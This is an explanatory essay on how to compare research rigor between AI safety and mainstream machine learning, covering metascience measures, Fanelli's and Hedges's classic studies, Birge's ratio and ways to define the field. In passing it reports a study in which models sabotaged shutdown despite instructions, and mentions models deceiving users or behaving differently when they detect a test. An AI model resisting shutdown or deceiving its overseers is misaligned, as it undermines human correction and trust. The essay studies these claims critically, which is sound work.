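# How to compare research rigor between scientific fields, and how such comparisons go wrong

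## What it means to compare the rigor of two fields

Rigor in research is the care with which a study's design, analysis and reporting protect its conclusions from error. Researchers in metascience, the empirical study of how scientists do, report and check research, try to measure that care across many papers. Much of metascience developed in medicine and psychology, where other teams repeated published studies and often failed to get the same results. Comparing two fields is harder than assessing one, because the fields may publish in different places, make different kinds of claims and draw on different kinds of researchers. Any of these differences can produce a gap in scores that has little to do with care.

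People often compare AI safety with mainstream machine learning. Machine learning is the study of computer systems that learn from data. AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems, though writers disagree about what it includes. "Mainstream" machine learning is the machine learning research that isn't counted as AI safety. The two overlap in practice because many safety researchers run machine learning experiments with the same tools and submit papers to the same conferences as mainstream researchers.

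### The dispute

Informal verdicts on AI safety research tend to be unfavourable. Many appear on LessWrong, a forum used by safety researchers. There, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* includes the complaint that safety research gets less peer review (criticism by independent experts before publication), that posts on sites like LessWrong are therefore worse on average, and that much of the work lacks the feedback loops of ordinary science. Other commenters reason from general expectations: a lot of science is poor, this field is young and has no settled methods, and advocates and journalists amplify its most striking results.

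The forum writer mocny chlapik argues that safety researchers repeat a bad habit of machine learning by collecting "safety" samples, computing a metric and comparing models on it, with barely any discussion of how well the samples represent real risks. The writer's own experience is with one part of the field, societal biases in AI systems.

Other papers ask what evidence safety claims should rest on. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that they need far stronger evidence than ordinary machine learning provides, because a failure rate that is negligible elsewhere could hide a catastrophic failure. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) addresses developers' claims that a highly capable model is safe enough to release. Developers routinely withhold the material outsiders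 would need to test these claims, so the claims with the largest consequences are often the least reproducible. The paper argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, should hold such claims to at least its ordinary standard. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which examines studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception, also calls for stronger evidence. But it rejects a single standard for every paper, because a claim about what a model does needs less support than a claim about why it does it.

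These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the forum critics describe what the research is like, while the others mostly say what it should be like. None of them is enough yet to support a ranking of the two fields.

If mocny chlapik is right that safety researchers have copied a fault from machine learning, the two fields are equally bad in that respect. To show that safety is worse, a critic would need the rate of the fault in both fields, measured in the same way on papers of the same kind. The complaint about LessWrong posts compares forum posts with reviewed research, so even if it is right, it doesn't show whether safety papers at a conference are weaker than the other papers there.

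Those who want stricter evidence would have to show how often safety papers make claims that call for it, and how often the papers supply it. Navaie has made a small start with a pilot that scored ten papers on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with keeping AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine had a substantive discussion of limitations. One person did all the scoring, and with only ten papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as about 28%. The pilot also included no mainstream papers, so it cannot show that safety papers are independently checked less often than machine learning papers. Navaie counts limited independent verification among the habits of mainstream AI research too. Safety work could beat machine learning on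 every ordinary measure and still fall short of what its own claims require.

### What rigor consists of

Comparisons of rigor are difficult partly because people mean different things by the word. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) criticize AI researchers for mostly equating rigor with the correct use of mathematical, statistical and computational methods, along with large benchmarks (standard test sets) and many competing systems. They propose six facets instead: the background knowledge a study builds on, the norms and values that shape it, the clarity of its concepts, its methods, its reporting and its interpretation. They argue for this broader view but don't count how often AI research fails on any of the six. Four dimensions matter most when comparing papers, and recent AI research provides an example of each.

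*Design* is how a study is arranged to distinguish the favoured explanation from its rivals. One team reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down, even when told to allow shutdown, and interpreted this as self-preservation. As Gupta and colleagues recount, a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. A control condition with clearer instructions could have separated these explanations from the start.

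*Analysis* is what researchers do with their data. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly scored the same set of model answers for misalignment, changing only the settings of the "judge", a language model that grades the answers. The share of answers scored as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A paper that reports one figure from one judge, without testing other settings, leaves out this uncertainty.

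*Reporting* is what researchers tell readers about their work. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which predict how much people will like a film or a product. A researcher can average a system's performance over all ratings, over users or over items, and the three averages may favour different systems, depending on the data. If the researcher does not report which average they used, readers cannot tell how much the result depends on that choice.

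*Interpretation* is the step from findings to claims. A high score on a mathematics benchmark might support the claim that a system answers textbook questions in linear algebra accurately. The claim that it reasons like an expert mathematician needs much more support, including some reason to think the benchmark measures reasoning.

A paper can do well on one dimension and badly on another. An author may release all the code and run every experiment ten times, then claim far more than the results support. In Navaie's pilot, nine papers in ten discussed their limitations but only one in ten met the marker for transparency and disclosure, so a single total would have hidden the most useful part of the result. The dimensions also differ in how easily an outsider can judge them. For each facet, Olteanu and colleagues ask whether the authors made their choices explicit and whether those choices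 were appropriate. A careful reader can usually tell from the text whether the choices are explicit, but judging whether they are appropriate often takes an expert, and experts disagree.

### Where the two fields publish

Most comparisons start from published work, and publication means several things in these fields.

Machine learning research is usually published in conference papers, which reviewers read and score before the conference accepts them. The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, just under a quarter (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Review on this scale is uneven. ICML, another large machine learning conference, involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment there that compared policies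 on reviewers' use of language models. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under a total ban said they had used one anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited use admitted at least one forbidden use. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, so the survey is better evidence about whether reviewers follow rules than about whether they misjudge papers.

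Journals also review papers, but on a rolling schedule instead of once a year. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers from three journals in its programme, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and their status is easy to misread. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, a rate close to that of its main track, but the reviewers were judging plans for meetings rather than papers. Each workshop's organisers then decide whether to call for papers and how closely to review them, so a paper "accepted at a NeurIPS workshop" may have been reviewed carefully or hardly at all.

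Researchers in both fields routinely post preprints, which are manuscripts shared on a public server such as arXiv without waiting for peer review. Many preprints later become conference papers, so readers have to look up whether a given preprint has since been published.

Forum posts matter much more in AI safety than in machine learning. The Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, explained its rules in 2021 on the page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. About 50 to 100 members could publish immediately without review, while other people's submissions were checked first, which could take a few days. The page describes readers' ratings after publication as a kind of "peer review". This system does filter research, but for members, the forum screens the person before publication and readers judge the text only afterwards.

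Companies also publish on their own blogs. Anthropic describes its *Alignment Science Blog* as a place for research notes and early findings that the team does not think merit full publication, but the blog also lists work that the team wrote up as papers. Staff inside a company may read a paper closely before it goes out, but for different purposes than a reviewer's. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the news site Transformer, one anonymous former employee of one company, OpenAI, said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts there, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than merit.

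Safety researchers bypass peer review partly because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Another reason is that some work doesn't fit the existing venues. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, describe work that deserves a stricter assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it improves no benchmark score. Their solution is the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began inviting submissions in 2026. It won't represent the whole field, because its editors expect to reject benchmark papers without review, along with tests of model behaviour that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance.

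Venue and field are separate. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the dominant alignment methods, including training models on human ratings of their answers, appeared at or around NeurIPS. Anyone who compares Alignment Forum posts with NeurIPS papers is comparing work that conference reviewers never saw with the one in four submissions they accepted, and would probably find a gap in rigor even if every author came from the same field.

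### Three questions in one

The sentence "field A is more rigorous than field B" can answer at least three questions.

- **Typical reliability:** if a reader picks up a paper from each field at random, which is more likely to hold up?
- **Enforced norms:** which field demands more of its authors, through rules, reviewers and penalties?
- **The effect of membership:** would the same people, with the same resources, do more careful work in one field than in the other?

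An invented example shows how the answers can come apart. Suppose that good practice means running each experiment several times and reporting the spread of the results. Machine learning conferences require this in writing and safety venues do not. Company labs, which have computing power to spare, do it in 80% of their papers, whichever field the paper belongs to. University groups manage 40%, again in both fields. Now draw 100 papers from each field:

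| | Company labs | University groups | Papers with repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25 papers, 20 with repeated runs | 75 papers, 30 with repeated runs | 50 of 100 |
| AI safety | 75 papers, 60 with repeated runs | 25 papers, 10 with repeated runs | 70 of 100 |

A typical safety paper is 20 percentage points more likely to follow this practice than a typical machine learning paper. Machine learning has the stricter norm, but in this example the norm doesn't seem to lead anyone to follow the practice. If the only other difference between the fields is which kinds of organisation write the papers, that difference explains the whole gap, and the field itself has no effect, because a lab is equally careful in both.

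Norms can also affect which practices papers report. Olteanu and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Geiger and colleagues that researchers in fields with well-established standards follow good practice far more often but mention it less, presumably because everyone takes it for granted. If that is right, someone who scores papers by what they state will give the more careful field a lower score.

People arguing about rigor switch between these questions without saying so. The forum complaint about peer review starts as a claim about typical quality and becomes a claim about causes when it attributes the lower quality to the lack of review. Vishwarupe and colleagues are asking for a norm, and if a conference adopted it, the papers it had already published would be no more reliable.

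A comparison has to begin with a question and a measure that fits it. The researcher then sets a rule for which papers belong to each field and samples papers from comparable venues. Next, the researcher writes a rubric, a set of rules for scoring papers, and checks that different people who apply it reach the same scores. If software or a language model does some of the scoring, it needs the same check. Re-running part of the published work shows whether the results of high-scoring papers can be reproduced. Last, the researcher separates the effect of the field from the effect of who produced the work. Readers who only want to know which papers to trust can skip this step, but it is necessary for crediting or blaming the field itself.

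## Choosing what to measure

Nobody can observe care directly, so comparing two fields means measuring something that usually accompanies it. The choice of measure can determine the result, as two classic comparisons of the natural and social sciences show. One counted how often papers confirm their own hypotheses, and the social sciences came out worse. The other checked how well repeated measurements agree and found hardly any difference.

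### Candidate measures

Researchers can choose from at least six kinds of measure. Each has its own weakness when the papers come from different fields.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead across fields |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting practices | What authors disclose and which habits are common | A practice may be vital in one field and pointless in another |
| Rubric scores | Quality of design, analysis and interpretation | Judges from different fields may apply different standards |
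| Counts of errors | Definite mistakes, such as figures that contradict each other | Papers with more checkable numbers offer more chances to find a mistake |
| Share of positive results | Possible bias towards welcome findings | The share also depends on which hypotheses researchers choose to test |
| Consistency of repeated measurements | Whether stated margins of error are realistic | An error common to all the studies leaves no trace |
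| Success on re-running | Whether a result survives a second attempt | Re-running is costly, and some fields share too little material to allow it |

Reporting practices are usually the easiest of these to count. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) covers papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a competitive venue for medical imaging research. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed others. Only 13% of those on classifying images, and 10% of those on outlining structures within images, included a significance test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference. Omitting the test is a weakness in papers that make this kind of claim, but the same measure would be unfair to much of chemistry. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, points out that physical scientists rarely use such tests, because their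 questions often have a yes-or-no answer or their data contain very little noise.

Experts can judge parts of a study that a checklist misses. In an experiment described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers used 19 criteria to rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publication before anyone knows the results. The Registered Reports scored much higher on the rigor of their methods and analysis, but no differently on novelty or creativity. If the raters had simply liked the format, they would probably have rated it higher on everything. The comparison worked because the papers covered similar topics. When physicists rate physics and psychologists rate psychology, a 4 out of 5 may not mean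 the same thing to both groups.

The best measure depends on the question being asked. Re-running published work comes closest to testing typical reliability, while reporting practices are a better guide to a field's norms. Researchers can use any of the six measures to estimate the effect of belonging to a field, as long as they compare similar producers.

### The hierarchy of the sciences

The two classic comparisons both bear on an idea from the 1830s, when the philosopher Auguste Comte ordered the sciences from simple and general subjects, such as astronomy, to complex ones, such as human society. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, give a modern version in which researchers agree less easily on theories, methods and the meaning of new results as their subject matter becomes more complex. The "harder" sciences are those in which researchers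 agree more easily.

The two rivals to this hypothesis are that a sharp line divides the natural from the social sciences, and that the disciplines have no order at all. Biology is the test case because only the hierarchy puts it in the middle. Fanelli and Glänzel took 28,893 papers published at the start of 2012 in 12 disciplines and measured features that they expected to vary with agreement. In a field with more agreement, for instance, papers should be shorter, because authors have less to justify, and their references should be more recent, because disputes end sooner. On most of the features, biology fell between the physical and the social sciences.

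That is evidence of how much researchers agree, which differs from how careful they are, since a whole field can agree on a mistake. Fanelli and Glänzel mention that large teams, one of their signs of agreement, might reflect more funding. They also describe an earlier argument by the sociologist Stephen Cole, who accepted that physics has a larger and more solid "core" of textbook knowledge than sociology but held that agreement at the research front is equally low in every field. Comparisons of rigor are mostly about new papers, and the solidity of a field's textbooks is a poor guide to the rigor of its new papers.

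### Counting positive results

Fanelli's 2010 study looked at the research front. He reasoned that scientists tend to find what they expect, and that clear theories and strict methods leave them less room to do so. He therefore predicted that softer fields would report more positive results.

He searched 10,837 journals for the phrase "test* the hypothes*", where each asterisk stands for any ending. When a discipline had more than 150 matching papers, he drew a random sample. He counted a paper as positive if it reported full or partial support for its first hypothesis, and as negative if it reported no support.

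Of the 2,434 papers, 84% were positive. The rate ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Fanelli also expresses this gap in odds, which makes it sound larger. Psychology and psychiatry had 10.8 positive papers for every negative one and space science had 2.4, so the odds of a positive paper were about 4.6 times as high in psychology and psychiatry. Adjusting for papers that tested several hypotheses brings the ratio to about five.

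The order had exceptions. Physics and chemistry had higher rates of positive results than the general social sciences, and applied disciplines had high rates whatever their subject. Even where the statistical models fitted best, they reduced the error in predicting a paper's result by only 5.1%.

#### What a positive rate is made of

Fanelli names three things that determine how often papers report a positive result: how many of the tested hypotheses are true, the statistical power of the studies (the chance that a study detects a real effect), and the rigor of the testing. He includes bias, such as leaving negative results unpublished, under rigor.

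An invented example shows how these combine. Researchers in fields A and B each test 1,000 hypotheses, in studies with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate. Researchers in field A test hypotheses that are likely to be true and publish every result. Those in field B test unlikely ones and publish all their positive results but only one in ten of the negative ones.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
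| True hypotheses | 800 | 200 |
| Positive results | 720 correct, 10 false | 180 correct, 40 false |
| Negative results | 270, all published | 780, of which 78 published |
| Positive share of published results | 73% | 74% |
| False share of positive results | 1% | 18% |

The positive rates are almost equal, although researchers in field B don't report most of their negative results and nearly a fifth of their reported discoveries are wrong. If the studies in field A had only 50% power, the positive rate there would drop to 41%, and the field would look less biased because its studies were less likely to detect real effects.

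*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes distinguishing such fields by their "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. In its example, the gap is minus 7 percentage points for field A, where 80% of the hypotheses are true, and plus 13 for field B, where about 61% of the published hypotheses are true. But calculating the gap requires an independent estimate of how many hypotheses are true, which a count of positive papers doesn't provide.

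Fanelli argues that statistical power can't explain why the physical sciences tend to have fewer positive results, because their studies usually have more power, which should produce more positive results. The remaining explanations are that fields differ in how often their hypotheses are true or in how rigorously they test them. Social scientists may choose hypotheses that they already have good reason to believe, or they may have more freedom to analyse their data until a result appears. Fanelli accepts that the study can't separate these explanations.

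Later work suggests that publishing habits strongly affect the rate of positive results. *An excess of positive results*, by Scheel and colleagues, used Fanelli's search phrase to find ordinary psychology papers and compared them with Registered Reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but 44% of 71 Registered Reports. This 52-point gap within one discipline is more than twice the gap between Fanelli's highest and lowest disciplines. Some of the gap may arise because authors choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. Many Registered Reports are replications, but excluding them raises the rate only to 50%.

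A low rate of positive results isn't necessarily a sign of rigor. In parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, 16% of the hypotheses that researchers registered in advance produced significant results, compared with 64% in one similar analysis of mainstream psychology, according to *Study preregistration*. Parapsychologists may have stricter methods, after a long effort to eliminate bad practice, or the effects they look for may not exist, and the low rate is equally compatible with both explanations.

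#### Objections to the coding

Fanelli coded the papers himself and knew which field each one came from. Someone who expects psychologists to confirm their hypotheses may read an ambiguous psychology abstract as a confirmation. He calls this a major limitation but offers two pieces of evidence that his coding was reliable. An untrained assistant with brief written instructions gave the same code in 18 of 20 cases. In a separate analysis of the same papers, positive results were correlated with other factors thought to increase bias, and he had not known about those factors when he coded the papers.

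The first reply is weak. With only 20 papers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Two coders who share an expectation about psychology can also agree with each other and both be wrong. The second reply is better, because a coder's knowledge of the field could not directly produce a link with factors the coder hadn't seen. But it doesn't show how much of the difference between fields came from the coding.

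A deeper problem is that fields may use the search phrase differently. Sociologists might write "test the hypothesis" mostly when the test succeeds, and astronomers mostly when it fails. Fanelli can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely to explain the whole pattern. He adds that such a difference would still need explaining, because it would follow the supposed hardness of the fields so closely. In his view, it would suggest that physical scientists try harder to refute their hypotheses, which again supports the hierarchy. That conclusion is too strong, because the difference could come from writing habits. It would also mean that the search had found different kinds of paper in different fields.

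Searching for this phrase also misses a lot of research. The search found no usable papers in mathematics journals, and Fanelli notes that most social and behavioural research is qualitative, descriptive or speculative and appears in books, which the search did not cover.

A researcher would first have to decide what counts as a positive result in machine learning, where many papers report that a new method beats the old ones. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that the share of papers at major AI conferences with "state-of-the-art" in their abstracts often exceeds 30%. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions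 of the traditional methods. The 79% figure is much better evidence of poor rigor than the 93% figure, since a new method might really be better.

A different difficulty in AI safety is that the same result can count as positive or negative. When researchers break a safeguard, one coder could reasonably record a positive result because the attack succeeded, while another could record a negative one because the safeguard failed. Unless the coding rules settle such cases in advance, the measured difference between the two fields will partly reflect the coders' choices.

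### Consistency of repeated measurements

In *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, Hedges (1987) compared fields by checking whether teams measuring the same thing got answers that differed by more than chance would explain. Each team's standard error indicates how large the chance differences should be. This method doesn't depend on whether results are positive.

He used a statistic that the physicist R. T. Birge had introduced in 1932. Suppose that k studies produce the estimates T₁ to Tₖ with standard errors S₁ to Sₖ. Each study gets a weight, w = 1/S², so that precise studies count for more, and M is the weighted average of the estimates. Birge's ratio is then

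R = [w₁(T₁ − M)² + … + wₖ(Tₖ − M)²] / (k − 1)

If the studies differ only by chance, R should be close to 1. A larger value means they disagree more than their stated errors explain.

For example, suppose three estimates are 10 with a standard error of 1, 12 with a standard error of 1, and 14 with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1, 1 and 0.25, and the weighted average is 25.5 / 2.25, or 11.33. The three terms in the sum are 1.78, 0.44 and 1.78, which add up to 4. Dividing by k − 1 = 2 gives R = 2.

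Some other works, including *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), use the name for the square root of this quantity, which is 1.4 for the same three estimates. Readers need to check which version a paper uses. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) gives a ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the strength of gravity. That is the square-root form, and Hedges's form would be about 13.

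#### Physics against social science

For physics, Hedges used the 1980 review by the Particle Data Group, which collects measurements of subatomic particles. He took the masses and lifetimes of "stable" particles, a well-understood area, and kept every property with at least ten studies, which gave him 13 reviews. For social science, he assembled 13 reviews on subjects such as sex differences in mental abilities, the effects of school desegregation, and whether teachers' expectations change pupils' IQ. He picked them partly for variety and partly because they used suitable statistics or he already had the data.

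The mean ratio was 2.11 in physics and 2.09 in social science. The medians, which a few extreme reviews can't distort, were just as close, at 1.62 and 1.61. Hedges reports statistically significant disagreement in six of the 13 reviews for each field, although his social science table contains seven that pass the usual threshold.

These figures are less precise than they look. The ratios vary so much from review to review that, even if both sets were random samples, the difference between the means would have a margin of error of about 1.1, which is as large as the gap between perfect consistency and the values Hedges found. Hedges concluded only that the data don't support the common belief that physics is markedly more consistent, and that a firm verdict would need more data.

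The method also favoured social science in one respect. In six of the 13 social science reviews, Hedges allowed for expected differences between groups of studies, such as those on children and those on adults, and measured only the disagreement that remained. He did not do this for the particles.

Reviewers in the two fields also differ in how readily they exclude studies. The Particle Data Group had left out 34% of the studies in the 13 physics reviews. Its reasons include preliminary data, poor quality, a missing standard error and disagreement with other results. Leaving those studies out lowered the mean ratio from 2.11 to 1.43. Social scientists had kept every study, so Hedges removed some himself. When the studies in a review disagreed significantly, he dropped the one that contributed most to the disagreement, and repeated this until the rest agreed well or he had removed a fifth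 of the studies. He removed 4.3% of the studies overall, which lowered the mean ratio from 2.09 to 1.32.

The rules for dropping studies had different aims, so the figures don't show that physics has eight times as many bad studies. Hedges chose each study to drop so as to reduce the disagreement as much as possible, while the physicists often had other reasons. In one of their reviews, on the lifetime of the neutral pion, they dropped five of 11 studies and the ratio rose from 3.79 to 4.04. A researcher should apply the same deletion rule to both fields and report the ratios before and after.

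Hedges considered whether his examples were typical. Some other areas of physics look worse, since Birge had found ratios of about ten for atomic weights. Hedges was more concerned that his social science examples might not be typical, because he had chosen reviews with rigorous methods and many other reviews contain serious mistakes.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) has since made a much larger comparison, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined standard error. If researchers judged their errors well and the errors followed a normal distribution, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than two standard errors. The actual figure was 16% in particle physics and 18% in medicine, so researchers in both fields underestimate how far apart their results will be, and by similar amounts. This supports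 Hedges's main point, although it compares particle physics with medicine rather than with social science.

### Why consistency is not accuracy

Birge's ratio measures disagreement relative to researchers' stated errors. In the worked example, doubling all three standard errors cuts the ratio from 2 to 0.5, although the estimates are as far apart as before. A field with small, noisy studies can therefore look very consistent. Hedges discusses a related objection, that disagreements in physics may be tiny in absolute terms even when they amount to several standard errors. Bailey found that physicists do often have smaller errors relative to the quantity they measure, and reduce those errors faster. A comparison of fields should report the size of the errors alongside the ratio.

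The ratio also can't reveal an error that all the studies share. For example, adding 5 to each of the three estimates leaves it at 2. Bailey recounts how physicists at a large particle collider spent years measuring the mass of the Z boson without knowing that electric current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing their magnets. Experiments in the same tunnel could have agreed perfectly even though they shared this error.

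Researchers' results may also shift towards the answer they expect. Bailey found that physics measurements agree better when they appear close together in time, which suggests that either expectations or shared methods influence them. He found no such effect in medicine. He also looked at trials in which many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results. In these trials, 35% of pairs of measurements differed by more than two standard errors, about twice the rate in physics or medicine. Many of these trials involved difficult chemical analyses, so expectations may account for only part of the difference.

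Selective publication can also make results agree. Suppose that, in the worked example, the team with the lowest estimate, 10, doesn't publish it because the result is disappointing. The ratio for the other two estimates is 0.8, which suggests excellent agreement, and the average rises from 11.3 to 12.4. The published estimates are now more consistent but probably less accurate. This is one way Fanelli and Hedges could both be right. If social scientists hold back unwelcome results, they will report more positive findings, and those findings will agree more closely than the full set of results would.

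The similarity of the repeated studies also matters. Physicists who measure a particle's lifetime are all measuring the same thing, whereas a desegregation programme differs from one school district to the next. *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (2017) discusses projects in which many laboratories followed one protocol with identical materials. Where the results still varied beyond chance, the excess made up 21% of the total variation on average. That corresponds to a Birge ratio of about 1.3, well below the 2.1 that Hedges found when the studies differed in design.

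Researchers can use this measure in few parts of AI research yet, because it needs several teams to estimate the same quantity and report their margins of error. Navaie's pilot suggested that such independent repeats are rare in alignment research. A team that runs its own experiment five times gets five estimates, but they aren't independent, because they share the same code and data and any mistakes in them.

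### A common standard or one fitted to the purpose

Fanelli and Hedges each applied one measure to every field. Navaie argues that the usual measure of AI research is wrong for safety work, for two reasons. First, alignment researchers must show that nobody can make a system do something harmful, whereas mainstream researchers usually set out to show that it can do something. Second, mainstream researchers tend to report average performance, but alignment research must put a limit on the worst outcomes, including rare ones and those an attacker would look for. A study can meet one of these demands and miss the other, for example by searching for harmful behaviour and then reporting only its average frequency.

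Of two equally careful studies of the same size, one can be adequate for its claim and the other far too weak. With 1,000 test questions, a researcher can estimate a model's average accuracy to within about three percentage points, which is enough for many claims about performance. If another researcher runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no dangerous failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.3%. The model could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. Even that limit assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they won't if an attacker chooses the inputs or the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

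One objection to separate standards is that they make the fields' scores impossible to compare. If coders mark safety papers on worst-case testing and machine learning papers on average performance, a lower mark for safety might mean worse research or a stricter standard, and nobody could tell which. Scores on such items can also reflect a paper's subject rather than its rigor. In Navaie's pilot, all four papers on attacking models or making them robust reported worst-case results, and none of the other six did.

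Scoring only the items common to both fields is not enough either. Papers in both fields might share their code and report their uncertainty, while the safety papers also declare systems safe after a few hundred tests that were not designed to make them fail. The common score would miss this fault, even though it is the most serious one in the sample.

One solution is to fit the standard to the claim instead of the field. Navaie's proposal partly does this, since its requirements are much lower for exploratory work than for claims that someone will use to justify releasing a system. The same principle can apply to machine learning. A paper which states that no tampering can fool an image classifier makes a claim about the worst case, whatever its field. A safety paper which shows that a model can deceive its users makes a claim about what a system can do, so a few well-documented cases may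 be enough to support it.

Coders would then score every paper on a set of common items and add further items only where a paper's claims call for them. Here are some invented results for 100 papers from each field:

| Item | Papers it applies to | Machine learning | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the uncertainty of the main result | All | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Compares with a strong rival method | Those claiming that a method is better | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
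| Searches for the worst cases | Those claiming that a failure does not happen | 3 of 10 | 20 of 50 |

Safety papers score ten percentage points higher on the common item. In each field, half of the papers claiming that a method is better make a proper comparison. Of the papers claiming that a failure does not happen, 40% in safety and 30% in machine learning search for the worst cases, but ten machine learning papers are too few to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

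The last row also shows that 30 of the 100 safety papers rule out a failure without having searched for it properly, compared with 7 of the machine learning papers. Safety researchers in this example do at least as well on every item, but they make more unsupported claims of this kind because they make so many more such claims overall. The report should give both results in separate rows, with their denominators. A single total would obscure both results, and it would change with the mix of claims in the sample even if the quality of the research stayed the same.

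## Deciding which papers count as AI safety and which as machine learning

Comparing AI safety with mainstream machine learning requires a rule for sorting papers into one field or the other, and there is no obvious rule for what counts as AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it.

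### Ways to draw the boundary

#### Keywords

A keyword search is the easiest way to find AI safety papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After screening, they kept 383, about one in seven. Such short stems also match papers on aligning images or on robust statistics, which may have nothing to do with safety.

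A stricter list misses papers instead. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase in many areas of machine learning. Yet the phrase names a problem the search was meant to cover, that systems can fail on data unlike their training data. The list included "error correction", which may be why the search turned up research on spelling.

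Most researchers screen the papers they find, and the screening rule determines which ones count as AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. That rule can put two papers with the same method and results in different fields because of a sentence in the introduction.

#### Citation clusters

Papers on the same problem tend to cite one another, even when they use different terms. Toner and Acharya used a CSET map that clusters the world's research papers by citation. They looked for three kinds of safety research: robustness (preventing failures in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (understanding the inner workings of models) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want instead of specifying it directly).

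They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and discarded clusters in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

This method finds safety papers that a keyword search would miss, but it also includes nearby papers on other topics. Toner and Acharya estimated that between 62% and 96% of the papers in each cluster were relevant, which implies that roughly one paper in six was not safety research. The method also missed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out much of the field's technical agenda, because its cluster, which included books on futurism, did not meet the search criteria. Toner and Acharya described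 that cluster separately. Clusters also change as new papers appear. By the time the study came out, CSET had updated its map and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, which is a good reason to save the list of papers when using clusters.

A simpler citation rule starts from known safety papers. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong author gathered about 350, found about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and kept the roughly 3,000 that a language model confidently classed as safety. The author acknowledges that the result is biased towards the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts. The rule also misses papers by newcomers who work on a safety problem without citing the usual literature.

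#### Authors' labels and conference subject areas

Authors often label their papers with keywords, and conferences ask them to choose a subject area. They know their work well, and they choose these labels before anyone scores the papers for rigor. But they may attach the word "safety" to a loosely related paper, or leave it off a relevant one because they wrote it for another purpose. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, suggests looking outside the labelled field for useful work that lacks the safety label for this reason.

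When authors choose a subject area for their paper, they have to use the conference's categories. ICLR, one of the three big machine learning conferences along with NeurIPS and ICML, has one area for "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" and another for interpreting learned representations. Counting only the first area as AI safety would include papers on protecting personal data and leave out most interpretability research. Finer categories help, and a Hugging Face dataset of accepted ICML papers contains 84 primary areas, but the categories differ from one conference to another.

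#### Community membership

A researcher could instead count the papers from known safety organisations. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that these counts are too low because they omit relevant work from outside effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to many safety organisations. Such counts can also include papers on other subjects by people who work at a safety organisation.

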